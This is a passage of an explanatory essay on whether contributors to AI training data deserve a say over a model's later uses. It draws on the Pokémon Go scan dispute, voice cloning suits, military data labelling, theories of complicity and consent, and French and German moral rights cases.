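# Should people whose data trained a model have a say over what it is used for?

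## What contributors ask for, and how their data becomes part of a model

Companies train artificial intelligence models on material that other people produced, such as books, photographs, voice recordings, forum posts and computer code. A contributor is a person whose work, personal data, recordings or paid labelling a company used to train a model. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and a deployer is whoever puts it to use, which may be the developer itself or a customer the contributor has never heard of. Most public argument concerns permission and money, but a narrower dispute concerns purpose. Some contributors would accept the training but object when an army, a police force or a political campaign uses the model, and they want a say in that. Copyright law, data protection, computer science and moral philosophy all bear on whether they should have one and by what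 means, and the answers from these fields don't fully agree.

### The Pokémon Go case

In June 2026 the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported that players of the phone game Pokémon Go had helped to build a navigation system now intended for military drones and robots. NL Times' *Scans by Dutch Pokémon Go players may have helped develop technology* (2026) summarises the findings in English. For years players had filmed their surroundings in return for in-game rewards. Those scans now belong to Niantic Spatial, which split from the game's original developer, Niantic, and were used to train a model that lets a machine work out its position from camera images when GPS fails. In December 2025 Niantic Spatial announced a partnership with Vantor, an American company that supplies mapping software and satellite imagery to defence and intelligence customers.

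Trouw reported nearly 30 billion scans from hundreds of millions of players. Gioino (2026), in *Pokémon Go players built a 30-billion-photo map that's now training robots*, gives 30 billion images instead, which is much more likely. A scan is a short video that yields many images. Brachmann and Prisacariu (2024), in *Building a Large Geospatial Model to Achieve Spatial Intelligence*, wrote on Niantic's behalf that the company received about a million scans a week, each with hundreds of images. At that rate, and with 200 images per scan, Niantic would have collected 30 billion images in about three years, but 30 billion scans would have taken more than five centuries. The number of people who scanned is probably also well below the number who played, since scanning was optional and Niantic limited it to players who had reached level 20 and did not have child accounts.

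Niantic's *Limited release of Reality Blending and PokéStop scanning coming to AR functionality* (2020) invited players to film landmarks for up to ten seconds at a time so that the company could make 3D maps and improve the game's augmented reality (AR), which places virtual objects in a live camera picture. A help page promised players "new types of AR experiences" and in-game rewards. Neither text mentions robots or defence. By late 2024, Brachmann and Prisacariu were listing robotics and autonomous systems among the uses they foresaw.

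The legal terms were far broader than the invitation. Under Niantic's terms of service dated 29 May 2025 (Niantic, 2025), a player who submits a scan grants a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free licence that outlives the player's account. Niantic can transfer the licence, which then covers the recipient's "services, products and technologies". The player also agrees, as far as the law allows, not to exercise moral rights, which are authors' non-economic rights in their works. Most of the scanning took place under earlier versions of the terms, and Kotaku quotes Niantic Spatial as saying that the scans were subject to the terms that applied at the time. Niantic Spatial's terms for its current services (Niantic Spatial, 2026) explicitly list training AI models as a purpose of the licence. Neither licence excludes military work. Within months of the game's launch, WIPO (2017), the United Nations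 agency for intellectual property, was already asking who owned the pictures and location data the game used.

Niantic Spatial accepts that the scans trained its models but plays down their contribution, telling Trouw that they went into an "early version" and Kotaku that they were "one component". It denies that its deal with Vantor includes sharing the scans. PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones* reports that the company also said Vantor has no access to the underlying data. When Trouw asked about the defence partnership itself, the company said it had "no new information to share".

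Vantor told Trouw that it would not use Pokémon Go data directly, but declined to confirm whether the model it planned to deploy had learned from the scans. Kotaku reports a broader denial, that no Pokémon Go data went into creating the model, but the narrower version fits better with later reporting. Taylor (2026), in *Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*, reports that both companies said the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on) and that nobody had passed the scans to Vantor.

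Much of the coverage conflates two claims. The first is that Niantic Spatial gave Vantor the players' recordings, which both companies deny and no one has produced evidence for. The second is that Niantic Spatial trained a model on the recordings and that Vantor will use the model. This doesn't require sharing any recordings, so denying data sharing doesn't refute it. Niantic Spatial's statement that its models are "not a copy of or a means of accessing" the scans is reassuring to a player who worries about privacy, but it doesn't address the concern of a player who opposes a war.

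For the second claim, there is good evidence about how the model was trained but less about how it is used. In the partnership's announcement, Vantor (2025) describes people and vehicles on the ground finding their position by matching camera images against Niantic Spatial's model, while aircraft match theirs against Vantor's own terrain data. Both then share one coordinate system. On that description, drones would navigate mainly by Vantor's data, and the players' data would help with positioning on the ground. In the same announcement, however, Brian McClendon, Niantic Spatial's chief technology officer, credits the company's "Large Geospatial Model" with giving the joint system its common frame of reference. Gioino reports that hundreds of millions of real-world scans went into that model. Android Authority's *Have Pokémon Go players been unwittingly helping military drones find their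 targets?* (2026) found nothing that directly linked Vantor's positioning work to player data. That is a fair conclusion about Vantor's own software but harder to defend for the joint product.

The phrase "early version" may also understate the scans' role. In March 2026 McClendon told Gioino, in the present tense, that the company treats player data as high-quality training material that helps it make sense of poorer data from elsewhere. A company spokesperson added that the model increasingly learns from data that business customers supply. The players' scans influenced later versions if Niantic Spatial built those versions on the early one, but not if it started over without the scans. The company has not said which it did. In June 2026 both partners called the project early-stage, and no public evidence shows a model trained on players' scans guiding a weapon.

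Floris De Hingh, a 34-year-old who had played since 2016, called the news "tragic" in Trouw and mentioned his opposition to the American war against Iran. He had also filmed inside an apartment, although Niantic Spatial describes the scans as showing public points of interest such as statues and fountains. Jeroen van den Hoven, professor of ethics and technology at TU Delft, told the paper that players had been misled and had contributed to military applications "perhaps minimally but still effectively". How much such a small contribution matters morally is a separate question. The companies respond, correctly, that scanning was voluntary. Tom Sulston of the Australian think tank Digital Rights Watch replied in Taylor's article that most people do not read long legal documents before playing a video game.

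### From data to a model in use

Van den Hoven also told Trouw that it is hard to say which parts of the model came from Pokémon Go. The way developers make models explains why, and also determines when a contributor can intervene.

A developer first collects material by copying it from the web, taking it from its own users, licensing it or paying people to produce it, and then cleans it. Niantic, for example, blurred faces and licence plates. Contributors have the most power during collection, when a player can decline to scan and a publisher can refuse a licence or set conditions, but that is also when they know least about what will happen to their data. Cleaning can weaken their position later. Niantic said that it did not tie scans to player accounts, which protects privacy but means that players who change their minds may be unable to show which scans to remove.

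The developer then trains the model, which starts as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with more or less random values. Software shows the model an example and has it predict something, such as the next word in a sentence or where someone took a photograph. The software measures how wrong the prediction was and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Contributors have no part in this stage and usually learn of it afterwards, so only a court or regulator can interrupt it.

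A finished model is a set of weights. It doesn't store its training photographs as files, although models can sometimes reproduce pieces of what they trained on. How far one person's contribution spreads through the weights depends on the design, and Niantic's system shows two extremes. Brachmann and Prisacariu describe more than 50 million small networks, with over 150 trillion weights in total, that together cover more than a million places. Each network has about three million weights on average and compresses the images of one location. A scan of a particular fountain affects the network for that fountain, so removing the scan would mean retraining something small. The large geospatial model is meant to pool what the local networks have in common, so that when players have filmed only the front of a church, it can use thousands of other churches to predict what the back looks like. A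 scan made in Utrecht could then slightly alter an answer in Chicago. Unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been there, is much harder in the pooled case.

Developers then usually train a general model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. Paid labellers supply much of this material by writing example answers or marking which of two answers is better. They can refuse an assignment if they know what it is for. A deployer with access to the weights can also train the model further. It could, for example, adapt a general vision model to aerial images of vehicles without asking anyone whose pictures trained the original.

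At release, the developer decides who gets the model and on what conditions. It may keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, which lets it cut off a customer. Or it may publish them as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but then it has little beyond the licence to control how people use the model. Release is the natural point for a use restriction, a rule against using the model for a named purpose. Contributors can get one only through the developer, by contract, legal right or pressure. Developers can also release data at this stage. Niantic gave part of its scan collection to academic researchers, and a later change in its policy would not affect copies that others hold.

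The contested use appears only at deployment. Gioino reports that Coco Robotics is using Niantic Spatial's system to steer about 1,000 delivery robots in Los Angeles, Helsinki and other cities. Vantor would be another deployer. Players have no agreement with either company and may learn of them from a newspaper. By then they can complain, campaign or appeal to a regulator, but they can withhold only future scans.

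### Who the contributors are

The legal grounds people can invoke depend on how their data entered the training set. Copyright law usually gives authors, including illustrators, musicians and programmers, some standing even if they never dealt with the developer. Platform users, such as the Pokémon Go players, posted or uploaded something under terms of service, so the company can point to an agreement. People whom someone else recorded or photographed, such as a passer-by in a player's video or a speaker whose voice is in an archive, may have agreed to nothing. Data protection law is their main protection, and it applies only as long as they remain identifiable.

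Paid labellers have a contract and a wage, so they can't complain of unpaid work, but they may still object to what the model is used for. Someone who ranked chatbot answers for a few weeks may be as unhappy as a novelist to find the model in a targeting system. Communities are a harder case because their members may share an interest in what a model does with their material, while no single member has the authority to speak for the rest. This could apply to the speakers of a small language, or to an indigenous group whose songs a researcher taped decades ago.

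One person can belong to several of these groups. De Hingh is a platform user, arguably the author of some short films, and the occupant of a home that appears in them. Niantic's lawyers evidently saw that players might be authors, since they asked players to give up the exercise of their moral rights.

### Five demands

Objections to AI training tend to arrive in a bundle, and the demands inside it need different remedies.

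Some contributors don't want their data used at all. In Trouw, the British game designer Adrian Hon advised Pokémon Go players to stop scanning. Others want to be paid. Players received game items, but they might reasonably think this too little for material that now supports a commercial mapping business. A third group wants credit, which costs little but requires the developer to keep a record of whose work it used. Under Niantic's terms, players specifically agree not to exercise the right "to be identified as the author".

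Some contributors accept the training, perhaps gladly, but ask that nobody use the model for certain purposes. Others ask to withdraw their data or permission after giving it. A say over a model's uses amounts to these two demands, and payment or credit does not satisfy them. A photographer with a generous licence fee can still object to the model's use in surveillance. A player who never wanted money may be delighted to have helped delivery robots but appalled to have helped Vantor.

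Restriction and withdrawal also differ from each other, though the same anger often prompts both. Restriction leaves the contribution in the model's weights and limits what the people running the model may do with it, so it depends on someone with the power to refuse a customer. Withdrawal takes the contribution out of every use, including the welcome ones. It may mean only that the developer leaves the data out of its next model, or that it must also alter the existing one. The difference is large for De Hingh, because Niantic Spatial says it no longer receives data from Pokémon Go. A withdrawal that covered only new scans would therefore change nothing, since the recordings that matter have already been used.

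## Whether contributing gives a moral claim over later uses

De Hingh's distress doesn't by itself show that Niantic Spatial owes him a say. People who think developers owe contributors a say give four reasons: complicity, the limits of consent, labour and property. Some of these would let a contributor forbid a use, while others would support only a warning, a payment or a vote. They are also much stronger for some contributors than for others, as three cases show.

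### A novelist, a voice actor and a labeller

A novelist's book might be in a corpus that a developer collected from across the web without contacting the novelist, who may not know the book is there. If the book has 100,000 words and the corpus has 10 trillion, the novelist wrote one hundred-millionth of the corpus.

A voice actor can be at the other extreme, because a company can clone a voice from one person's recordings. Paul Skye Lehrman and Linnea Sage sued Lovo, a Californian text-to-speech company, for allegedly cloning theirs. According to The Decoder's *Voice actors sue AI company over alleged unauthorized voice clones*, both took jobs through the freelancing site Fiverr, Lehrman to supply samples for academic research and Sage for internal radio tests. The law firm Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) adds that the people who hired them used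 pseudonyms and turned out to be Lovo employees or founders. Lovo paid for the recordings and then sold clones of the two voices to its subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". These are the actors' allegations, not court findings.

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to help analysts sort drone video and choose targets, is the best-documented case involving paid labellers of drone footage. The Intercept (2019) reported that in October 2017 Google, then a contractor on the project, sent raw aerial images and labelling instructions to CrowdFlower, a crowd-work company later called Figure Eight. Its workers marked objects in the images so that Google's software could learn to tell buildings and trees apart. A Figure Eight account executive confirmed that the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

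Krystal Kauffman, a former data labeller, had a similar experience. In *Done Data Work?* (Kauffman, 2026), Kauffman describes marking cranes, whales and Galápagos tortoises in aerial images for a client called GeoHIVE. One day the instructions changed to marking border crossings, and the examples showed footpaths and tyre tracks in a desert. The pay was 25 to 65 cents for a set of 10 to 15 images. Kauffman did a few, stopped, and then found that GeoHIVE belonged to Maxar Intelligence, a defence contractor now called Vantor, which has partnered with Niantic Spatial.

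Data labelling for military use is growing. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine to train drones. Anyone labelling that footage would almost certainly recognise that it shows a war.

### Complicity

The complicity argument starts from a widely shared idea about conscience:

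1. A person whose work helps to bring about a wrong takes part in it.
2. Nobody should have to take part in what they believe to be gravely wrong.
3. So a developer should not put a contributor's work to a use that the contributor believes to be gravely wrong.

Deciding what counts as taking part is difficult. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, details an influential answer from the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz. On Kutz's view, people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally participate in it, "independently of the actual difference I make". Kutz (2010), in *Complicitous Accountability*, applies this to the bombing of Dresden and regards every participant as implicated in the firestorm. If that is right, a tiny contribution is not grounds for excusing a contributor from responsibility or dismissing their moral claim.

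Two of Kutz's examples resemble the labeller's case. An engineer designs control modules and has reason to believe that the company also puts them in land mines. Miriam, who has pacifist leanings, does research in a university laboratory that the US Defense Department funds. She says "I only work in the lab", but Kutz replies that the work makes sense only as part of the funder's project. Pauer-Studer finds this too psychological, since some people are very good at mentally separating their job from its consequences. Pauer-Studer proposes asking instead whether their description of their role is coherent given what the organisation does. "I only draw boxes around vehicles" is coherent if the client builds driverless cars, for which Figure Eight also supplied labels, but not once the labeller knows that the client picks targets.

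Neither version supports the novelist's claim, because the book makes sense without any military project and the novelist never intended to join one. *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2013) extends Kutz's principle to people who knowingly participate in a collective harm, but the novelist did not knowingly participate either.

Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin give causation a larger role. For Lepora and Goodin (2017), in *On complicity and compromise*, complicity is a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits, and it comes in degrees. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, an online summary of their framework, gives it as a formula:

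blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the person acted voluntarily, knew they were contributing and knew that the act they contributed to was wrong. Contribution depends on things like how essential the help was, how close it came to the harm and whether anyone could reverse it. Blame for contributing and blame for sharing the wrongdoer's purpose are both multiplied by responsibility, so a person who knew nothing bears no blame. A novelist who knew everything but did not share the army's purpose would bear almost none, because the contribution is so slight and remote. A labeller who carries on after learning what the images are for bears more blame, because they have full knowledge and their contribution is much closer to the harm.

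Contributors who weren't told how their work would be used can have been wronged even though they are blameless. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is blameless in Lepora and Goodin's scheme, yet the robber has wronged the teller. A platform that hides a military client from its workers likewise gets help that some of them would have refused. In Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), Joan Kinyua, president of Kenya's Data Labellers Association, described the result to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism: "once you find out, then you're going to continue blaming yourself". The investigation found that Appen, which hired Somali speakers in Kenya to transcribe recordings, had $17 million in US military contracts between 2005 and 2020. Nobody can say which transcription jobs, if any, were for those contracts, and this is part of the workers'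 complaint.

For labellers, the complicity argument supports a right to know what a task is for and a right to refuse it. To provide both, Kauffman proposes that platforms let workers tick a box to exclude themselves from weapons and surveillance projects, since platforms already exclude workers from tasks based on what phone they own. Platforms could do this without naming the client. The option would help less for workers who need the money, and it would do nothing about labels already delivered.

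### Small contributions, taxpayers and toolmakers

Critics of contributors' claims often argue that one contribution makes almost no difference. *Permission to Learn*, a report from the British think tank Onward, cites "the low marginal value of any individual work" and the impossibility of getting permissions at the scale of the internet. One novelist's work probably does have little influence on a large model, though measuring influence is a separate technical problem. This is a good reason to doubt that one novelist should control what the model does.

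The small contribution of one book is a weak reason for refusing to leave a novel out. If one book hardly matters, a developer loses hardly anything by skipping it, apart from the work of keeping track of what to exclude. Salvaggio (2024), in *Context, Consent, and Control*, objects to the inference that because there is so much data, nobody's data matters. Salvaggio's example involves far fewer people than have written for the web. Researchers at Stanford turned a live stream from a San Francisco laundromat into a dataset, which Chinese military researchers later used to analyse how people walk. That analysis ended up in a system for identifying Uighurs, a persecuted minority, and the system already existed by the time Stanford withdrew the dataset.

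Another objection is that many people contribute to things they hate without getting a veto over them. Taxpayers fund wars, teachers train future soldiers and toolmakers sell to anyone. According to the publisher's description of Lepora and Goodin (2015), which opens with the taxpayer example, the ways of being involved in others' wrongdoing are not all morally equivalent.

The taxpayer comparison is a strong argument against an individual veto, since a state could not function if each citizen could strike out items of spending. But taxpayers in a democracy get a published budget and a vote, and contributors to AI models usually get neither. Teachers differ from contributors because a pupil grows up to make decisions and can answer for them. Toolmakers can't recall a hammer, but they know roughly what they are making and can turn down an order. Google's staff did something similar over Project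 Maven when several quit and others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the work. Figure Eight's account executive told The Intercept he was not aware of any discontent among the crowd workers who labelled images for the project, but they had no opportunity to protest because they didn't know they had worked on it.

### The scope of consent

A contributor who agreed to something can argue from the limits of that agreement:

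1. Consent permits only the uses it covers.
2. Contributors who consented did so for particular uses, such as improving a game or recording an audiobook.
3. So any further use of their contribution goes ahead without their consent, and needs some other justification.

Nobody disputes that consent to one use can exclude others. Lending someone a car for errands does not allow them to enter it in a demolition derby (Bromwich 2023, *The Scope of Consent*). The disagreement is over what sets the limits. Woodard's *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* distinguishes three accounts. On the first, consent covers whatever the giver intends to permit, and on the second, it covers what the giver succeeds in communicating. Dougherty (2021), in *The Scope of Consent*, rejects both and argues that scope depends on the evidence about how to interpret the consent. If the owner of a summer home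 tells a guest "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, the guest may still bring a Labrador.

Dougherty counts only evidence that both sides must reasonably accept, including evidence that the person receiving consent has a duty to seek. How much evidence is enough depends partly on how harmful a misunderstanding would be. If the actors' version of events is true, Lovo fails on all three accounts of consent, since both sides knew the stated purpose and it did not include a commercial voice service.

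Pokémon Go is a harder case. If consent depends on intention, a player who meant only to help with a game did not consent to military navigation. If it depends on evidence, Niantic can cite its terms of service, which cover almost anything. But the invitation players actually saw was about augmented reality, and the company could have asked for their consent with one more screen in the app. Unread terms seem to be weak evidence of consent to a use this contentious and this far from the game, though Niantic's lawyers would say that a contract is the best evidence there is. Woodard's main complaint about Dougherty's principle is that it gives the two sides little help in settling such a dispute, because they will disagree about which evidence is reasonable.

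A voice actor may agree to audiobook narration, but the resulting model could make political endorsements or deliver hate speech in the same voice. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025), by Pistilli and Trevelin of the AI company Hugging Face, concludes that nobody can give informed consent to outputs that nobody can foresee. That is true of particular sentences but less convincing about kinds of use, because an actor can rule out advertising for political parties without imagining every possible advertisement. SAG-AFTRA, the American performers' union, has struck deals with voice companies that give members some say over how their voices are used, although Pistilli and Trevelin are unsure how far these protect anyone. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026), by researchers at Sony AI, also argues for conditional permission instead of a single yes or no.

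The consent argument supports a veto where a use clearly falls outside the permission, because the contributor never gave the developer that right and the developer has to ask for it. Its weakness is that a contributor can sign the right away. If Niantic's invitation had plainly mentioned defence customers, many players would have lost their claims, though they could also have declined to take part. Labellers can make a decent consent argument too. They agreed to a task, sometimes after being given a harmless-sounding reason, and the company left out the fact most likely to change their minds. The novelist cannot make this argument, having agreed to nothing, and must show that training needed permission in the first place.

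### Labour and a fair return

The labour argument asks for a share in decisions:

1. A model's abilities come largely from the people who supplied its training material.
2. People who supply what an enterprise depends on deserve a fair return.
3. A fair return includes some control over the enterprise as well as money.
4. So contributors deserve a share in deciding what the model is for.

The step from deserving payment to deserving control needs the most defence. A farmer who sells wheat to a bakery is paid but has no say in what it bakes. Employees sometimes do get a say. German law, for example, gives workers at large companies seats on the supervisory board. The usual reason is that they spend their days under the company's decisions, and this applies quite well to data labellers. The sociologist Juliet Schor told The Intercept that workers should have the right to know what they are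 working on, and called it "a basic dimension of democracy". The same reason does not apply to a novelist whose work was used in training, who is more like a farmer whose wheat the bakery took without paying. The obvious remedy for that is payment, and *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* aims to provide it through a new right for copyright holders over AI training.

Payment settles the matter for some people. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), a study of creative workers, found that they tended to be less attached to projects done for an employer and were content with their pay. But it matters what the money was for. Lovo paid Lehrman and Sage for research recordings, which are priced differently from a commercial voice clone. Better pay also wouldn't answer Kauffman's objection, which was to helping catch people at a border.

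Low pay does strengthen the case for higher pay. According to AFP, Remotasks, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, pays labellers around one US cent for tasks that can take several hours, while another Scale AI subsidiary lists expert work at $30 to $50 an hour. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyan labellers have begun to organise against such conditions through the Data Labelers Association.

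The same reasoning can also support a claim by the public as a whole rather than by contributors. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues that because developers build models on publicly produced knowledge, the public should have access to the results, much as it has access to libraries. The novelist would then share in the model's benefits like everyone else, with no special power to limit them. The labour argument therefore supports payment for everyone who supplied something of value and a vote for those who work under the developer's direction, but not a veto for anyone.

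### Property and the human reader

Owners can usually set conditions on the use of what they own, which suggests a more direct route:

1. Creators own their works.
2. An owner may refuse a use of the property, or allow it on conditions.
3. Training a model uses the work.
4. So creators may refuse training, or allow it on condition that nobody uses the model for certain purposes.

The standard objection is that people learn from others' works all the time without permission. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that once something is public, readers are "free to read that information and learn from it" and may build new things with what they learn. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* (2025) considers a "learning right" that would let people view a work but not train on it, and notes that only the law could separate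 the two, because anyone who can view a work can also train on it.

In *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026), James McIntyre seeks a right that restricts machines without restricting human readers. Bozenhard's published reply, *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), describes two of his arguments. McIntyre first considers a strong property right, like a patent, that would cover learning from a work. Human learners' freedom of thought would usually override this right, but AI models have no moral status and so no such freedom, so the right would still apply to them. McIntyre ultimately doubts that authors have so strong a right, and prefers a comparison with art galleries. A gallery can admit visitors but ban cameras, and a website owner can likewise admit human readers but ban the crawlers that collect training data.

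In the gallery comparison, the right belongs to whoever owns the building. McIntyre accepts that creators often don't own the sites that show their work, but thinks they can negotiate with the owners. Bozenhard replies that few artists have the leverage to do so, least of all with Instagram, whose owner, Meta, trains on public posts going back to 2007. Even an author with a personal website gets limited protection. *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* explains that a notice to crawlers doesn't cover copies at web addresses the author doesn't control. Brookings' *The case for consent in the AI data gold rush* says that crawlers often disregard such restrictions.

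Bozenhard's alternative relies on "inspirational responsibility", the idea that people who draw on others' work can be praised or blamed for it and asked for their reasons, as a plagiarist can. An AI system can't, so restricting AI training need not restrict human learning. But the person or company that chose the training data can give reasons. Bozenhard acknowledges this but replies that responsibility would then be spread over too many people. That reply seems weak when a single company assembled the corpus. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right would follow.

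The human-learning objection holds up fairly well against these replies when applied to later uses. An engineer can read a physics textbook and then design a missile, and the textbook's author has no veto. A developer that trains a model on a novel and sells it to an army does something similar on a vast scale. If the developer's conduct is worse, it is because the developer copied the novel and didn't ask, and those complaints support a right to refuse training or to charge for it. A novelist with that right could demand a condition about war, but a developer that doesn't need any particular book would most likely leave the novel out.

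The objection has much less force against voice actors. Lovo's product was Sage's voice itself, not a few general lessons about speech learned from Sage. Neither side of the dispute over property helps labellers. They made their labels for training, so no analogy with reading is needed to justify that use, and the client normally owns the labels.

### When many people hold a veto

Even if the argument for a veto is sound, letting any contributor block a use makes the use less likely to go ahead as the number of contributors grows. If each contributor independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of objecting, the chance that none of 10,000 contributors objects is 0.999^10,000, or about one in 22,000. At the scale of the web, the chance is effectively zero, for medical advice or history homework as well as for war, provided that a few people dislike them.

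A voice actor's veto avoids this problem because blocking a use of the clone affects one product and wastes nobody else's contribution. Removal is also possible in practice. OECD's *French Voice Actors Win Removal of AI-Cloned Voice Models* (2026) records that 25 actors got the American platforms Fish Audio and VoiceDub to take down 47 cloned voices. The consent argument can therefore support a full veto here, as can the property argument if the actor has kept rights in the recordings. Payment for a narrower use does not remove that veto.

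Labellers could workably have a veto over their own next task, since the platform can give the task to somebody else. A veto over the finished model would run into the same problem of numbers as before. The novelist's best claims are to be told that the book is in the corpus, to be paid if payment is due, and to keep the book out of the next corpus. Beyond that, the novelist's objection to a military use has the same standing as a taxpayer's and could justify a vote at most.

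## The author's right to object to a damaging use of a work

In France and Germany, a novelist who has sold every economic right in a book can still sue to stop a damaging use of it. This is called the integrity right, and it is one of the moral rights that Niantic asked Pokémon Go players not to exercise. It is probably the closest thing in copyright law to what contributors want, because an author can object to the purpose of a use without having lost any money. Authors have used it, or tried to, against films and political parties. No court appears to have applied it yet to what a trained model is used for.

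### What the right protects and who holds it

Copyright's economic rights let authors charge for copies and performances, and authors can sell those rights. Moral rights are based on the idea that a work carries something of its author's personality, so mistreating the work injures the author. Gigante (1996), in *Ice Patch on the Information Superhighway*, cites a French commentator who wrote that the right clings to an author as the glow does to phosphorus. Because the right protects this personal connection, the author keeps it after selling the copyright, and a court can find an injury even when nobody has lost income.

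Article 6bis of the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty that WIPO administers, sets an international minimum for this right. Authors may object to the distortion or mutilation of a work, or to "other derogatory action in relation to" it, if this would harm their honour or reputation. The phrase about derogatory action matters most to contributors, because few of them complain that a developer has altered their work.

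French law, as written, is more generous. *Article L121-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, published in translation by French Business Law, gives authors a right to respect for their name, their status as author and their work, without mentioning honour or reputation. The right is "perpetual, inalienable and imprescriptible", meaning that it never expires, the author can't transfer it, and it isn't lost through disuse. Section 14 of the German Copyright Act lets an author forbid a distortion or other impairment of a work that is liable to endanger the author's legitimate intellectual or personal interests in it. Those interests extend beyond reputation, but because they must be "legitimate", German courts weigh them against the user's.

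Only a human author holds this right. *No Moral Rights for Companies* (2017) summarises a French ruling that a company does not gain it through an employment contract or by owning the physical object. A salaried illustrator therefore keeps the right, though special limits apply to film and software authors.

Many contributors aren't authors. A labeller who draws boxes around vehicles has almost certainly not created a work. Only the photographer has moral rights in a photograph, so a passer-by who appears in it has none. A voice actor who reads someone else's script is a performer, and French and German law give performers a separate but similar right. Pokémon Go players are a borderline case. In the European Union, a work has to reflect its author's free creative choices, and a ten-second film of a fountain, shot as the app instructed, may not meet that test.

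After an author's death the right passes to the heirs, which matters for AI because much training material is by dead authors. In France, if there is no competent heir, an interested person can ask a court for permission to act, but courts have been cautious about who qualifies. Gigante describes a 1964 case in which a writers' association objected to Roger Vadim's film of the eighteenth-century novel *Les Liaisons dangereuses*. The Paris court of appeal held that the association could not sue, though it suggested that the minister of culture could.

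French authors also can't waive the right in advance. They have to know what will happen to the work before they can consent to it. In 1959 a French court annulled a contract in which the entertainer Mistinguett had let a film producer decide how to portray her and her family. A clause like Niantic's would probably have little effect in France on a use that the author hadn't been told about. In Britain authors can't transfer their moral rights but can waive them in writing, so the same clause might work there.

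### Three disputes over films and songs

In 1948 Twentieth Century-Fox released *The Iron Curtain*, an anti-Soviet film with music by Shostakovich, Prokofiev and other Soviet composers. The music was in the public domain in the United States, apparently because the two countries had no copyright agreement. The composers, who lived under Stalin and had obvious reasons to want no association with the film, asked a New York court to stop Fox from using their music and names. Gigante reports that the court refused, because the public was free to use the music and because, in American law, "the very existence of the right" to object "is not clear".

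In France the composers complained to the police, who seized the copies of the film intended for French cinemas. Fox again argued that the composers had no rights because they had never registered their copyrights. In January 1953 the Paris court of appeal ruled that copyright in France does not depend on registration and upheld the seizure. Gigante uses the two cases to contrast American and French attitudes to moral rights, but acknowledges in a note that the Paris judgment rested on copyright. The court considered moral injury only when it set damages, finding the financial loss minimal and awarding money for the injury to the composers as authors. So the composers stopped a political use of their music by showing that they owned it, without having to prove that the film harmed their honour.

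The second dispute concerned John Huston's black-and-white film *The Asphalt Jungle*. Turner Entertainment licensed a colourised version to the French television channel La Cinq, and Huston's children and the screenwriter Ben Maddow objected. *Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law* identifies the central issue as whether they could invoke the integrity right. American law usually treats the producer as the author of a film made by hired people, which would have left Huston's heirs with no such right to inherit. French law counts the director as an author. In 1991 the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, decided that French law governed the question, and Turner and La Cinq eventually had to pay damages.

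For AI developers, the Huston case means that an American company can't rely on American law to determine who has moral rights in France. Gigante expected companies with assets there to be the most exposed. The case is less useful to someone who objects to the purpose their work is used for, because colourising a film changes it, whereas a contributor who opposes a war usually objects to a use that left the original unchanged.

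A German case deals with that situation. During the 2014 state election campaign in Thuringia, the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) played two songs by the popular band Die Höhner at its rallies. The songs came on just after the party's state chairman had finished speaking, as he went over to talk to voters. The party played the ordinary recordings and had paid its fees to GEMA, which licenses music on behalf of German songwriters. The band members sued as the songwriters. They won a preliminary injunction, then the main case in Erfurt in 2015 and the appeal in Jena in 2016.

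The NPD tried to take the case to the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice. In the Bundesgerichtshof's *Urheberrechtsverletzung durch eine politische Partei* (2017), the judges dismissed the attempt as inadmissible, because no more than €20,000 was at stake for the party. They went on to explain why it would have failed anyway, and gave four main reasons:

1. An author can object even though nobody has changed the work, because the way someone presents or uses it can be harmful enough. The NPD had made the songs part of the staging of its rally, and campaign use is especially likely to harm an author, even if the party only borrows the mood of the music.
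2. People who write popular songs do not have to expect an anti-constitutional party to appropriate them.
3. The band had already spoken out in public against the party's aims.
4. The party did not need these particular songs for its rallies.

The party lost even though it had paid GEMA. German courts read a transfer of rights in light of its purpose, and the judges held that songwriters who entrust their rights to GEMA transfer only the rights to usual and foreseeable kinds of public performance, which do not include campaign rallies. This reasoning is very close to the argument about the scope of consent.

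The judges found the appeal inadmissible and addressed the merits only in the alternative, so their reasons carry less weight than a full judgment would, although they presented them as an application of settled case law. They also left open whether songwriters can object to campaign use regardless of the party. The NPD was an unusual opponent, since Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already classified it as hostile to the constitution.

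### Is the work still in the model?

Suppose a songwriter who has campaigned against the arms trade learns that an army uses a language model trained on her lyrics. The integrity right protects works, so she would first have to show that the model contains one of hers.

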